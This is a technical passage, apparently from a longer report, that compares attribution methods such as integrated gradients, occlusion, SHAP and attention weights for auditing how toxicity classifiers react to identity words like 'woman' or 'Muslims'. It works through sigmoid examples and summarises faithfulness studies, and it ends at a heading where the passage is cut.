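Each entry in a token's gradient is the rate at which the probability changes as one number in the token's embedding increases. A single backward pass, the same computation that developers use in training, gives the gradients for all tokens at once.

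A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which is not the same as how much the token contributed. Input times gradient estimates the contribution by multiplying each entry of the embedding by its gradient:

$$x_i \odot g_i = (x_{i1}\,g_{i1}, \ldots, x_{id}\,g_{id})$$

In a linear classifier, each product would equal what that entry adds to the output. Real classifiers are nonlinear, so the product only estimates that contribution from the slope at one point, and the estimate is sometimes poor.

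Suppose a toxicity classifier computes a total $z$ and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The total starts at −2, "woman" adds 6, and the other words add nothing. For simplicity, let the embedding of "woman" be a single number $x = 1$, so that $f(x) = \sigma(-2 + 6x)$. Removing the word lowers the probability from $\sigma(4) = 0.98$ to $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$, a drop of 0.86. But the sigmoid is nearly flat at 4, with a slope of 0.018, so input times gradient is 6 × 0.018, or about 0.11.

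This problem, called saturation, can reverse comparisons between comments. If "woman" added only 2 to the total, the probability would be 0.50 and input times gradient would also be 0.50, nearly five times the score for the stronger influence.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an even starker example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays completely flat. On the flat part the gradient is exactly zero, although the input has changed the output by the maximum amount. Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path. The path starts from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input $x$:

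$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Software approximates the integral with an average over $m$ equally spaced points. With a baseline of zero in the sigmoid example, one point at the end of the path gives 0.11 again. Five points give 0.80, twenty give 0.85, and the exact integral is 0.86.

The exact integral matches the full rise in probability because integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means the scores of all the tokens add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$. Auditors can use this sum to check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum to within 5% of the correct value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend adding points if the sum is off.

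Completeness fixes only the total of the scores, and how it is divided among the tokens depends on the baseline and the path. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which every embedding is zero, which corresponds to no actual word. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding represents the extreme case of an unimportant word. That seems reasonable for a network trained from scratch on one task, but less so for BERT, whose embeddings come mostly from earlier training on general text.

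The method also revealed a fault similar to those a bias audit looks for. A classifier that sorted questions by answer type had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

### Turning a vector into one number

The gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients all give each token $d$ numbers, while an auditor needs one. If $v_i$ is the token's vector of scores, the two usual ways to reduce it are

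$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} v_{ik} \qquad\qquad \text{L2: } \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} v_{ik}^2}$$

Whether a token's gradient is summarized by its mean or its L2 length can determine whether the word appears to matter at all. A token with the gradient (0.4, −0.4) has a mean of 0 and an L2 length of 0.57. The mean keeps a sign, but positive and negative entries cancel. The L2 length avoids this cancellation but cannot show whether the word pushed the output towards the class or away from it.

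For the plain gradient, the mean has no obvious meaning, because it is proportional to the slope when every number in the embedding rises by the same amount, and no change of word does that. For input times gradient, the sum of the entries is easier to interpret, as it is the slope along the line from zero to the word's embedding. For integrated gradients, the sum is the token's share of $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$. The mean is this sum divided by $d$, so it ranks the tokens in the same order. If L2 lengths are used instead, completeness is lost, meaning the scores no longer add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$.

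The L2 length of a gradient is related to the effect of swapping words. Suppose the embeddings are (2.0, 1.0) for "woman" and (1.9, 1.1) for "man", and the gradient is (0.4, −0.4) as before. The gradient predicts that the swap will change the output by about 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08, even though the mean of its components is 0. Multiplying the L2 length by the distance between the embeddings (0.57 × 0.14) also gives 0.08. For any swap, this product is an upper limit on the change the gradient predicts. This may partly explain why L2 versions usually detect bias better than mean versions in Wang and colleagues' tests.

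### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients. It runs the classifier on the original text and again with token $i$ deleted or replaced by a neutral token, and takes the difference:

$$a_i^c = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus i})$$

In the sigmoid example, the occlusion score is 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86. This equals the integrated gradient because only one word has any influence. With a second influential word, the two methods give different scores. If the comment also contains "idiot", which adds another 6, the total is 10 and the probability is above 0.999. Removing either word leaves a total of 4 and a probability of 0.98, so occlusion gives each word a score of 0.02. Integrated gradients give each word 0.44, half of the 0.88 by which the two words together raise the probability.

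It isn't obvious which score an auditor should prefer. The score of 0.02 doesn't show that the classifier reacts strongly to "woman". But if "man" would add 5.5 to the total, replacing "woman" with "man" in this comment would change the probability by less than 0.0001, so the low score correctly suggests little individual unfairness.

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) shows how the surrounding words can reverse a word's occlusion score. In a review that calls a film "not interesting", removing "interesting" makes the text less negative, so occlusion scores the word as negative. That score is correct for this sentence, but it misrepresents how the classifier generally treats the word.

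Their alternative, sampling-and-occlusion, averages over contexts. To score a phrase $p$, it first blanks out the neighbouring words. A language model trained on the classifier's training texts then proposes new neighbours that fit the phrase and the rest of the text. For each proposal, the method runs the classifier once with the phrase and once with padding tokens in its place. The score is the average difference over the set of proposals $\mathcal{S}$:

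$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \big[ f_c(x \text{ with neighbours } s) - f_c(x \text{ with neighbours } s, \text{ without } p) \big]$$

Jin and colleagues used 20 samples and 10 neighbouring words, which required 40 runs of the classifier for each phrase. They tested the method on a BERT model that classified film reviews. The method's word scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the word weights learned by a simple linear classifier, compared with 0.22 for ordinary occlusion. For longer phrases, the correlation with human sentiment ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.41 for occlusion.

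These tests favour a method that averages over contexts, because a linear classifier gives a word the same weight in every sentence. They are good evidence that sampling-and-occlusion captures general tendencies, but much weaker evidence that it explains a single prediction better. An auditor could use the method to check whether a filter reacts to "Muslims" in many comments like the one being examined. One risk is that the language model learns from the same skewed data as the classifier. If "Muslims" appears mostly in hostile training comments, many of the sampled contexts will probably be hostile too.

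### LIME and SHAP

Occlusion removes one word at a time, while LIME and SHAP also remove words in combination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents LIME and SHAP as ways of fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input.

LIME starts by making many copies of the comment with random words missing and running the classifier on each copy. It then gives more weight to copies that resemble the original and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. The coefficient of each word is its score. If $z_i$ is 1 when word $i$ is present in a copy and 0 when it is missing, LIME chooses the coefficients $\phi$ that minimise

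$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f_c(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i} \phi_i z_i\Big)^2$$

where $x_z$ is the copy and $\pi(z)$ its weight. LIME usually adds a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small.

The coefficients depend heavily on the weights. The comment with "woman" and "idiot" has four copies, with probabilities of 1.00 (both words), 0.98 (either word alone) and 0.12 (neither). If all four have equal weight, each word's coefficient is 0.44. If the full text has a weight of 1, the copies with one word 0.5 each and the copy with neither 0.1, the coefficient falls to 0.19. As the weights concentrate on the full text and the copies closest to it, the coefficient approaches the 0.02 that occlusion gives.

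SHAP avoids this arbitrary choice by using Shapley values, which average a word's effect over every order in which the words can be added. Some researchers have tried to derive these values from attention flow, but SHAP calculates them from the classifier's output, so they describe the prediction itself. Adding "woman" first raises the probability by 0.86, and adding it after "idiot" raises it by 0.02, for an average of 0.44. The scores of all the words add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output with every word removed.

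An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of words, which for 30 tokens means more than a billion runs. KernelSHAP approximates it with a regression like LIME's, but with the weights

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $|z|$ is the number still present. The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and to the empty text, so the regression has to match the output exactly for both. With every subset included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a random sample of subsets, and its accuracy depends on how many it draws.

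### Passing contributions through the layers

DeepLift runs the classifier on the text and on a reference input, then passes the difference in output back layer by layer, using ratios of changes instead of gradients. In the sigmoid example, the probability changes by 0.86 while the total changes by 6. The ratio is 0.144, and multiplying it by the word's contribution of 6 gives 0.86, so saturation doesn't shrink the word's score. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different DeepLift scores, because these ratios, unlike gradients, don't generally combine correctly across layers. DecompX splits each token's vector into parts that come from the different input tokens, and carries these parts forward through the layers to the final classification step. Wang and colleagues use it only for encoder-only models. For decoder-only models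 they add progressive inference, which takes a prediction after each token and scores the token by how much the prediction changed at that point.

### Removing a word or replacing it

Perturbation scores, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline, compare a text that contains the group word with one that lacks it. Measures of individual unfairness compare the first text with one that names another group. In the sigmoid example, "woman" adds 6 to the logit and "man" would add 5.5. Replacing "woman" with "man" lowers the probability only from 0.982 to 0.971, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag both versions. The classifier relies heavily on gender words but treats the two groups almost equally.

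If $x_w$ is the text with "woman", $x_m$ the text with "man" and $x_\varnothing$ the text with neither, then

$$f_c(x_w) - f_c(x_m) = \big[f_c(x_w) - f_c(x_\varnothing)\big] - \big[f_c(x_m) - f_c(x_\varnothing)\big]$$

The effect of a swap is therefore the difference between two occlusion scores, here 0.8628 − 0.8515 = 0.0113. An auditor who looks only at the score of "woman" in the original comment misses the second score. High reliance on a word is a good sign of individual unfairness only if the other group's word would have had a clearly different effect.

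Low reliance can also mislead. Suppose the other words bring the total to 1, "woman" adds nothing, and "man" would subtract 3 because the classifier has learned to associate it with harmless comments. Occlusion, input times gradient, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline would all give "woman" a score of zero. But the comment has a toxicity probability of 0.73 with "woman" and 0.12 with "man", so the site would flag the first version and publish the second.

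Integrated gradients can measure the effect of substituting a word if the auditor uses the swapped text as the baseline. The scores then add up to the effect of the swap, and "woman" gets 0.01 in the original example. But this requires a good swap, and an auditor who has one can run the classifier on it directly. Integrated gradients would add information only where the swap changes several words and the auditor wants to know which of them mattered.

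### Choices that change the score

An auditor who reports that "woman" scored 0.86 also has to report the baseline, which is the input the score compares the text with. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a function that multiplies two inputs, which could stand for a classifier that reacts only when "hate" and "Muslims" occur together. Integrated gradients can correctly divide the credit between the two words in different ways, depending on the baseline. Each word gets half if the baseline contains neither, but "Muslims" gets all the credit if the baseline keeps "hate" and drops only "Muslims".

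The baseline also affects comparisons between methods. Suppose the −2 in the sigmoid example comes from friendly words rather than a constant. Occlusion still gives "woman" 0.86, since it leaves those words in place. Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline now start from a total of 0, a probability of 0.50, and give "woman" 0.72 and the friendly words −0.24.

For occlusion, LIME and SHAP, the corresponding choice is how to remove a word. Deleting "Muslims" from "Muslims live next door to me" leaves an ungrammatical fragment. A mask token keeps the position, but BERT was pretrained to predict masked words from their context, so it may partly restore what the auditor tried to remove. Padding tokens don't normally appear in the middle of a sentence. Sarpong and Commey warn that a classifier is extrapolating on such unfamiliar inputs, so a drop in probability may reflect the strangeness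 of the text more than the importance of the missing word. No way of removing a word is neutral, so it seems sensible to try at least two and distrust scores that change a lot between them.

The disagreement also depends on which output the method explains. If the auditor explains the total $z$ instead of the probability, input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion all give "woman" a score of 6. But users are affected by probabilities and thresholds, and a swap that changes $z$ by 0.5 can change the probability by 0.12 near the threshold or by almost nothing when it is close to 0 or 1.

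Finally, the auditor has to decide whether to keep each score's sign. Suppose swapping the group word raises the probability by 0.3 in one comment and lowers it by 0.3 in another, and the word's scores are −0.3 and 0.3 respectively. Individual unfairness is the same in both comments, but ranking them by signed score would put one near the top and the other near the bottom. Ranking by absolute value would treat them alike. For this reason, Wang and colleagues test occlusion with and without the sign.

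Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the classifier only if both methods explain the same output for the same units of text and treat missing words the same way. They suggest checking these conditions before interpreting a disagreement, and also checking that neither method has a large approximation error.

### Computing costs

Wang and colleagues measured how long each method takes to explain a prediction. They averaged the times across 200 race-related comments, processing one comment at a time on an H100, a high-end data-centre GPU.

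| Method | BERT (seconds per comment) | Qwen3-4B (seconds per comment) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| Gradient | 0.026 | 0.237 |
| Input times gradient | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 1.784 |
| DeepLift | 0.027 | 0.323 |
| Occlusion | 0.330 | 4.204 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.138 | 1.374 |
| DecompX | 0.074 | not used |
| Progressive inference | not used | 0.068 |

On BERT, running time and memory are hardly reasons to prefer one method to another. On Qwen3-4B, explaining 100,000 comments would take under 7 hours with gradients and almost 5 days with occlusion. Integrated gradients are faster than occlusion but need far more memory, about 102 GB on Qwen3-4B compared with 16 GB for occlusion, so Wang and colleagues had to split the computation across two GPUs.

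KernelSHAP took less than half as long as occlusion on both models. Since occlusion runs the classifier about once per token, KernelSHAP probably drew fewer subsets than the comments had tokens. A regression with more unknowns (tokens) than data points (subsets) has no unique solution, so weak results for KernelSHAP in this study may reflect the small number of subsets rather than a flaw in Shapley values.

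An audit needs fewer classifier runs than the figures for occlusion, which cover every token in the text. Measuring sensitive token reliance requires scores for only the sensitive tokens. For a comment with one such token, occlusion takes one extra run of the classifier, the same as a swap test between two groups.

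## Are attention scores less faithful than gradient scores?

Attention scores did worse than gradient scores in the first tests, which mostly used recurrent networks, an older design than transformers. On recent language models, attention often does better than the plain gradient. Which does better can depend on the task, the wording of the prompt and how the test removes words. Most of these tests grade a whole ranking of words, so a method can pass them and still give a misleading score to a single word such as "Muslim".

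### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should broadly agree with other measures of importance, and moving them to different words should change the prediction. They mainly tested recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry information forward. Theirs read in both directions, so the vector $h_t$ for word $t$ can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then gives each word one weight $\alpha_t$, and the network computes

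$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a list of learned numbers and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. With one layer and one weight per word, there is nothing to combine by rollout or flow.

They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. Across seven text classification tasks, the average $\tau$ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and occlusion. Gradients and occlusion generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

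Jain and Wallace also tried a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its attention weights correlated with gradients at a $\tau$ of 0.65 to 0.81 on the same tasks. This suggests that the disagreement between attention and gradients comes from mixing information between words before the attention layer, and much less from attention itself.

To see whether the weights mattered to the prediction, they shuffled them 100 times for each text. They also searched for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ as different as possible from the original $\hat{\alpha}$ that left the output almost unchanged:

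$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \hat{\alpha}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\hat{\alpha})| \le 0.01$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two sets of weights and cannot exceed 0.69. The search often found alternative weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive in both cases. Shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of 0.006.

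Suppose the vectors for "waste" and "was" both encode the negative tone of the whole review, so that either one alone would give a total of −4.6. Any weighted average of the two is also −4.6, a probability of 0.01, so moving the weights between them doesn't change the output. The exception in the experiments fits this explanation. When a network recognised diabetes in hospital notes, moving the weights did change the output, probably because a few specific words indicated the diagnosis.

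Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the last attention layer, regardless of what information those vectors contained from other words. Their classifiers sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. Some had a single attention layer over words, and others had a second one over sentences. Each had a recurrent network, a convolutional network that mixes only neighbouring words, or no encoder before the attention layer.

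They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the decision changed. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither this change nor removing a random item altered the decision of the recurrent models with two attention layers, even though these models usually attended to ten or fewer sentences.

Next they removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. Most gradient methods instead use the gradient with respect to the word's embedding. In all 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without mixing, attention did about as well as the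 gradient or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and had searched for alternative weights separately for each text. A trained network uses the same parameters to compute the weights for every text, so the search could produce combinations of weights that no single network would. Jain and Wallace had partly conceded this, noting that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the network's own attention layer.

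I think this objection considerably weakens the search for alternative weights, but it doesn't affect the low correlations, which are computed from the network's real weights.

The shuffling result still matters for an audit. If a network gives nearly the same output whatever its attention weights are, a high weight on "Muslim" is poor evidence that the output depends on the word.

In *The Elephant in the Interpretability Room* (2020), Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova questioned whether attention should be used as explanation at all and recommended methods designed to measure the importance of inputs, such as gradients, as Neely, Schouten and colleagues report in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022). Their recommendation is a sensible default, since attention weights exist to help the network compute its output. But even a method designed to measure importance can fail. Input times gradient,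 for example, badly understates a word's effect when the classifier is saturated.

These experiments also provide little evidence about BERT or Qwen3, which have many attention layers with several heads each. Serrano and Smith warned that such models might behave differently.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most later tests remove words from the text and run the classifier again. The two standard measures come from a 2020 benchmark called ERASER, and Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) restate them in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. Let $r_i$ be the words that a method ranks highest in text $x_i$, let $x_i \setminus r_i$ be the text without them, and let $f$ be the probability of the class in question. Over $n$ texts,

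$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i) - f(x_i \setminus r_i)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i) - f(r_i)\big]$$

An explanation should have high comprehensiveness, which means the probability falls a lot when the chosen words are removed, and low sufficiency, which means the chosen words alone give nearly the original probability.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. In the comment where "woman" and "idiot" each add 6 to the total, either word alone keeps the probability at 0.98, close to its value with both. A method that picks out only "idiot" therefore scores 0.02 on both measures, which is very good for sufficiency but very poor for comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct, because either word is enough for the classifier's decision and the method picked out only one.

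### Inputs the model never saw

Both measures share occlusion's weakness. They run the classifier on damaged texts, such as "gorgeous seductive" in place of a film review, and the classifier may simply handle fragments badly. A comprehensiveness test also removes words in the same way as occlusion, so it will tend to favour occlusion even where both mislead.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, address this problem by comparing each explanation with random sets of words and by removing words in two different ways. They keep the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest, delete or replace the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

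$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(x^r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the full text, $s(x^r)$ its score for the altered text and $s(\varnothing)$ its score for a prompt with no text. In their example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.78 for positive sentiment, "gorgeous seductive" scores 0.72 and the prompt with no text scores 0.50. The surviving share is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79.

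They then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method's choice beats, so choosing words at random would give about 50%. In the example, "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 46 of the 50 sets, a win rate of 92%.

Random sets are a useful control because removing text can by itself produce a high score. In a related test on the steps of a model's written reasoning, one configuration had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but the chosen steps beat random steps only 19% of the time.

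Infilling, the alternative to deletion, preserves the text's length by replacing the unwanted tokens with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that indicate a class. In the example it produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which lowers the surviving share to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. Infilled text is strange too, and the borrowed words can add meaning, so neither test is clearly the right one.

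### Attention against gradients in language models

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven decoder-only language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: identifying the sentiment of short film reviews, the sentiment of long ones, news topics, and whether one sentence follows from another. They computed attention scores by averaging the attention weights over all layers and heads.

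With the other words deleted, attention had a higher win rate than the gradient in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. On short reviews, attention's win rate was higher for all seven models, averaging 57% against the gradient's 47%. On long reviews, the averages were closer, at 69% for attention and 65% for the gradient.

Of the 56 English deletion settings (seven models, four tasks and two methods), 18 had a win rate below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty call worse than random. Fourteen of these used the gradient and four used attention. That description is too strong for some of them, since nine are within five points of 50%, about the margin of error that the researchers report for other settings. But the gradient clearly failed on four short reviews that they examined in Llama 3.1, where it selected words such as "a" rather than "gorgeous" or "heartfelt" and its win rate was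 0%.

Infilling changed several of the results for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Infilling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |

On Llama 3.2's sentence pairs, the gradient scored about 83% under both tests. Attention scored higher than that under deletion (86.4%) but far lower under infilling (42.6%), so which method looks better depends on the test. For Qwen 2.5, the two tests agree almost exactly, which is much better evidence that attention identifies useful words in that setting.

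The prompt can matter as much as the test. On short reviews, attention in GPT-2 beat the gradient by 11 points with a standard prompt and lost by 12 points with a minimal one. GPT-2 classified only 52% and 59% of the reviews correctly with these prompts, respectively, so the result may not hold for more accurate classifiers. Still, auditors of a prompted model should probably test the explanation method with the exact prompt the site uses.

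*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows a different flaw in existing tests. Some researchers randomly blank token embeddings instead of deleting tokens outright, keeping each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method that scores every token highly therefore keeps more of the text. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, attention 17 and the gradient methods 18 to 21. As a result, random scores got 0.132 on the sufficiency version of this test, where higher is better, while attention got 0.052 and the gradient methods at most 0.089.

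Huang and Chan correct this by raising all the scores in a text to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Two tokens with scores of 0.25 and 0.81 have an average of 0.53. If the target is 0.7, $\alpha = 0.5$ turns the scores into 0.5 and 0.9. Every method then keeps the same expected number of tokens, and the comparison depends on which tokens it favours.

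With this correction, last-layer attention and the gradient methods scored almost the same on sufficiency. On one of the two smaller models, attention averaged 0.49 over five datasets and the gradient methods 0.50 to 0.51, compared with 0.43 for random scores. On Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, attention did better than the gradient methods on both sufficiency (0.62 against 0.59 to 0.60) and comprehensiveness (0.42 against 0.37 to 0.39).

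Results were more mixed with ordinary deletion. Huang and Chan removed tokens in steps of 5% and recorded how often the model's decision flipped, so higher scores are better. For both Llama and Mistral, attention beat all four gradient methods on both sets of film reviews, but all four beat attention on yes/no questions about a passage. With Llama, for example, DeepLift scored 0.30 on these questions and attention scored 0.24.

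They also ran a version of the blanking test in which the model keeps the attention pattern it computed for the original text. Blanking a word normally also changes where the model attends, so fixing the pattern isolates the effect of the word's own content. In this version, several gradient methods did consistently better than attention on sufficiency, though the differences were small. On one model, DeepLift scored 0.584, compared with 0.569 for attention and 0.482 for random scores.

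This is roughly as expected, since attention weights show where information comes from but not what it contains. The ordinary version is probably more relevant to a bias audit, because a deployed classifier recomputes its attention when a word changes.

### Tests on BERT

The language model results may not apply to a fine-tuned BERT toxicity filter. Basu and Chakraborty ran a smaller comparison on BERT, where higher sufficiency scores again mean better explanations. On short reviews, LIME scored 0.62, integrated gradients 0.49, attention 0.40 and the plain gradient 0.39. On long reviews, the order nearly reversed, with the plain gradient at 0.52, attention at 0.39, LIME at 0.18 and integrated gradients at 0.15.

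On short reviews, attention and both gradient methods failed to beat random words by a statistically significant margin in any of the 500 texts. This is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because with 100 random sets per text, no p-value can fall below about 0.01. After correction for testing 500 texts, a method therefore has either at least 50 significant texts or none.

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, propose a method for transformer classifiers that combines attention, gradients and a comparison text. Let $A_i^\ell$ be the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and let $R_i^\ell$ be the vector at the same position for a reference text to which the classifier gives a score below 0.001 for class $c$. The score is

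$$I_i = \sum_{\ell} \hat{\alpha}_i^{\ell} \sum_{j} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_{ij}^{\ell}}\,\big(A_{ij}^{\ell} - R_{ij}^{\ell}\big)$$

where $\hat{\alpha}_i^\ell$ is the token's average attention weight in that layer. Subtracting the reference is meant to remove whatever the two texts have in common that has nothing to do with the class. The method repeats this with 30 references per class, tests each set of scores by deleting the top tokens one at a time, and averages the sets that do best.

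To compare methods, Han and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens from texts in four review datasets and measured the average fall in BERT's probability. Removing the highest-scoring tokens first should cause a large fall, and removing the lowest-scoring ones first should cause a small one. These are averages over the four datasets:

| Method | Highest first | Lowest first |
|---|---|---|
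| Last-layer attention | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.70 | 0.08 |

Contrast-CAT performs much better than the other methods, but part of its lead may come from its selection step, which uses a deletion test much like the one used to evaluate it. Rollout does worse than last-layer attention here, whereas Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed better with a blank-out test. The comparison leaves out plain input gradients and integrated gradients, so it can't show whether attention is less faithful than they are.

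The row for attention times gradient is very odd. The probability falls by 0.69 when its lowest-scoring tokens are removed first, almost as much as when Contrast-CAT's highest-scoring tokens are. With its ranking reversed, the method would therefore nearly tie with Contrast-CAT, the best performer. A reversed sign in the code could produce this pattern, but so could a real property of these models. Either way, the 0.07 is not good evidence that the method finds nothing, especially as Chen and colleagues found that a similar score agreed best with experts on slanted news.

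### Preferences for positions and words

Some explanation methods favour certain positions or words regardless of what the classifier has learned. Kamp and colleagues measured this by training ten copies each of BERT and ModernBERT, a newer relative, on texts with nothing to learn. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with a random label. The researchers recorded which token each of six gradient and perturbation methods scored highest. They did not test attention. A method with no preference for position should score each of the 20 positions highest equally often.

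The scores measure distance from that even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. In ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text, while preferences in BERT were mostly towards the end. On texts made up of 18 different punctuation marks, the plain gradient also had the strongest preference for particular tokens.

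A similar preference might explain why the gradient scored "a" higher than "gorgeous" in Llama 3.1, although that is a different kind of model. It would also mean that rollout is not the only method that can score "Muslims" differently at the start and end of a comment for reasons unrelated to how the classifier treats Muslims.

Kamp and colleagues then tried a task that the models could learn, detecting statements about causes. They joined three causal sentences, or three non-causal ones, and tested all six orders of each triple. If position didn't matter, the top-scoring word would move with its sentence and appear equally often in first, second and third place. With BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, particularly in non-causal texts. This preference was much weaker than the plain gradient's in the random sequences, which is reassuring for classifiers that work well.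 An auditor can run a similar check by moving the sentence with the identity word elsewhere in the comment and recomputing the score.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the preferences in the random sequences. Both were close to zero for every method, because deleting words hardly changes the output of a model that has learned nothing. The same could happen with a harmless comment that a toxicity filter scores near zero whichever words are deleted. A deletion test would then be of little use for judging the explanation.

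### When methods disagree

Jain and Wallace treated low agreement with gradients and occlusion as evidence against attention as an explanation. Neely and colleagues tested that reasoning by comparing attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLift and two approximations of SHAP, one based on integrated gradients and the other on DeepLift. They used a recurrent network and DistilBERT, with three trained copies of each model and 500 texts from each of five datasets.

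On the recurrent network, attention did differ from the other methods. For short film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLift had an average $\tau$ of 0.87 with each other, while attention had 0.11 with integrated gradients and 0.14 with DeepLift. On DistilBERT, almost no two methods agreed. For the same reviews, rollout had a $\tau$ of 0.05 with integrated gradients and 0.13 with DeepLift, but integrated gradients and DeepLift had only 0.05 with each other. Even the two versions of SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had a $\tau$ of 0.04 with each other.

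If low agreement disqualified attention on DistilBERT, it would disqualify the gradient methods too. When two rankings differ, at most one can match the true order of importance, and there may be no single true order. In the comment with "woman" and "idiot", occlusion and integrated gradients give very different scores, and both are correct because they measure different things. Neely and colleagues therefore advise researchers to stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods.

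A low $\tau$ can also overstate the disagreement between methods. In one review, almost every method highlighted "technically", yet the average $\tau$ between methods was 0.01. $\tau$ counts every pair of words equally, including pairs of unimportant words whose order is mostly noise. An auditor who cares about one identity word can instead compare that word's rank or score across methods.

A majority vote among explanation methods might work better, and Kamp and colleagues found some support for this. In all six combinations of model and random dataset, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it chose also had the strongest position preference. But related methods can share errors. On DistilBERT, integrated gradients agreed moderately with the version of SHAP based on them ($\tau$ of 0.39 to 0.55), which provides little independent confirmation. A vote among several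 methods built on the same gradients would mostly count the same result several times.

Neely and colleagues suggest asking people whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. This is a weak check on faithfulness because people judge plausibility. Basu and Chakraborty compared the chosen words with words that human annotators had marked in sentence pairs. For all three models they tested, the correlation between human agreement and win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value.

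### What the tests say about one sensitive token

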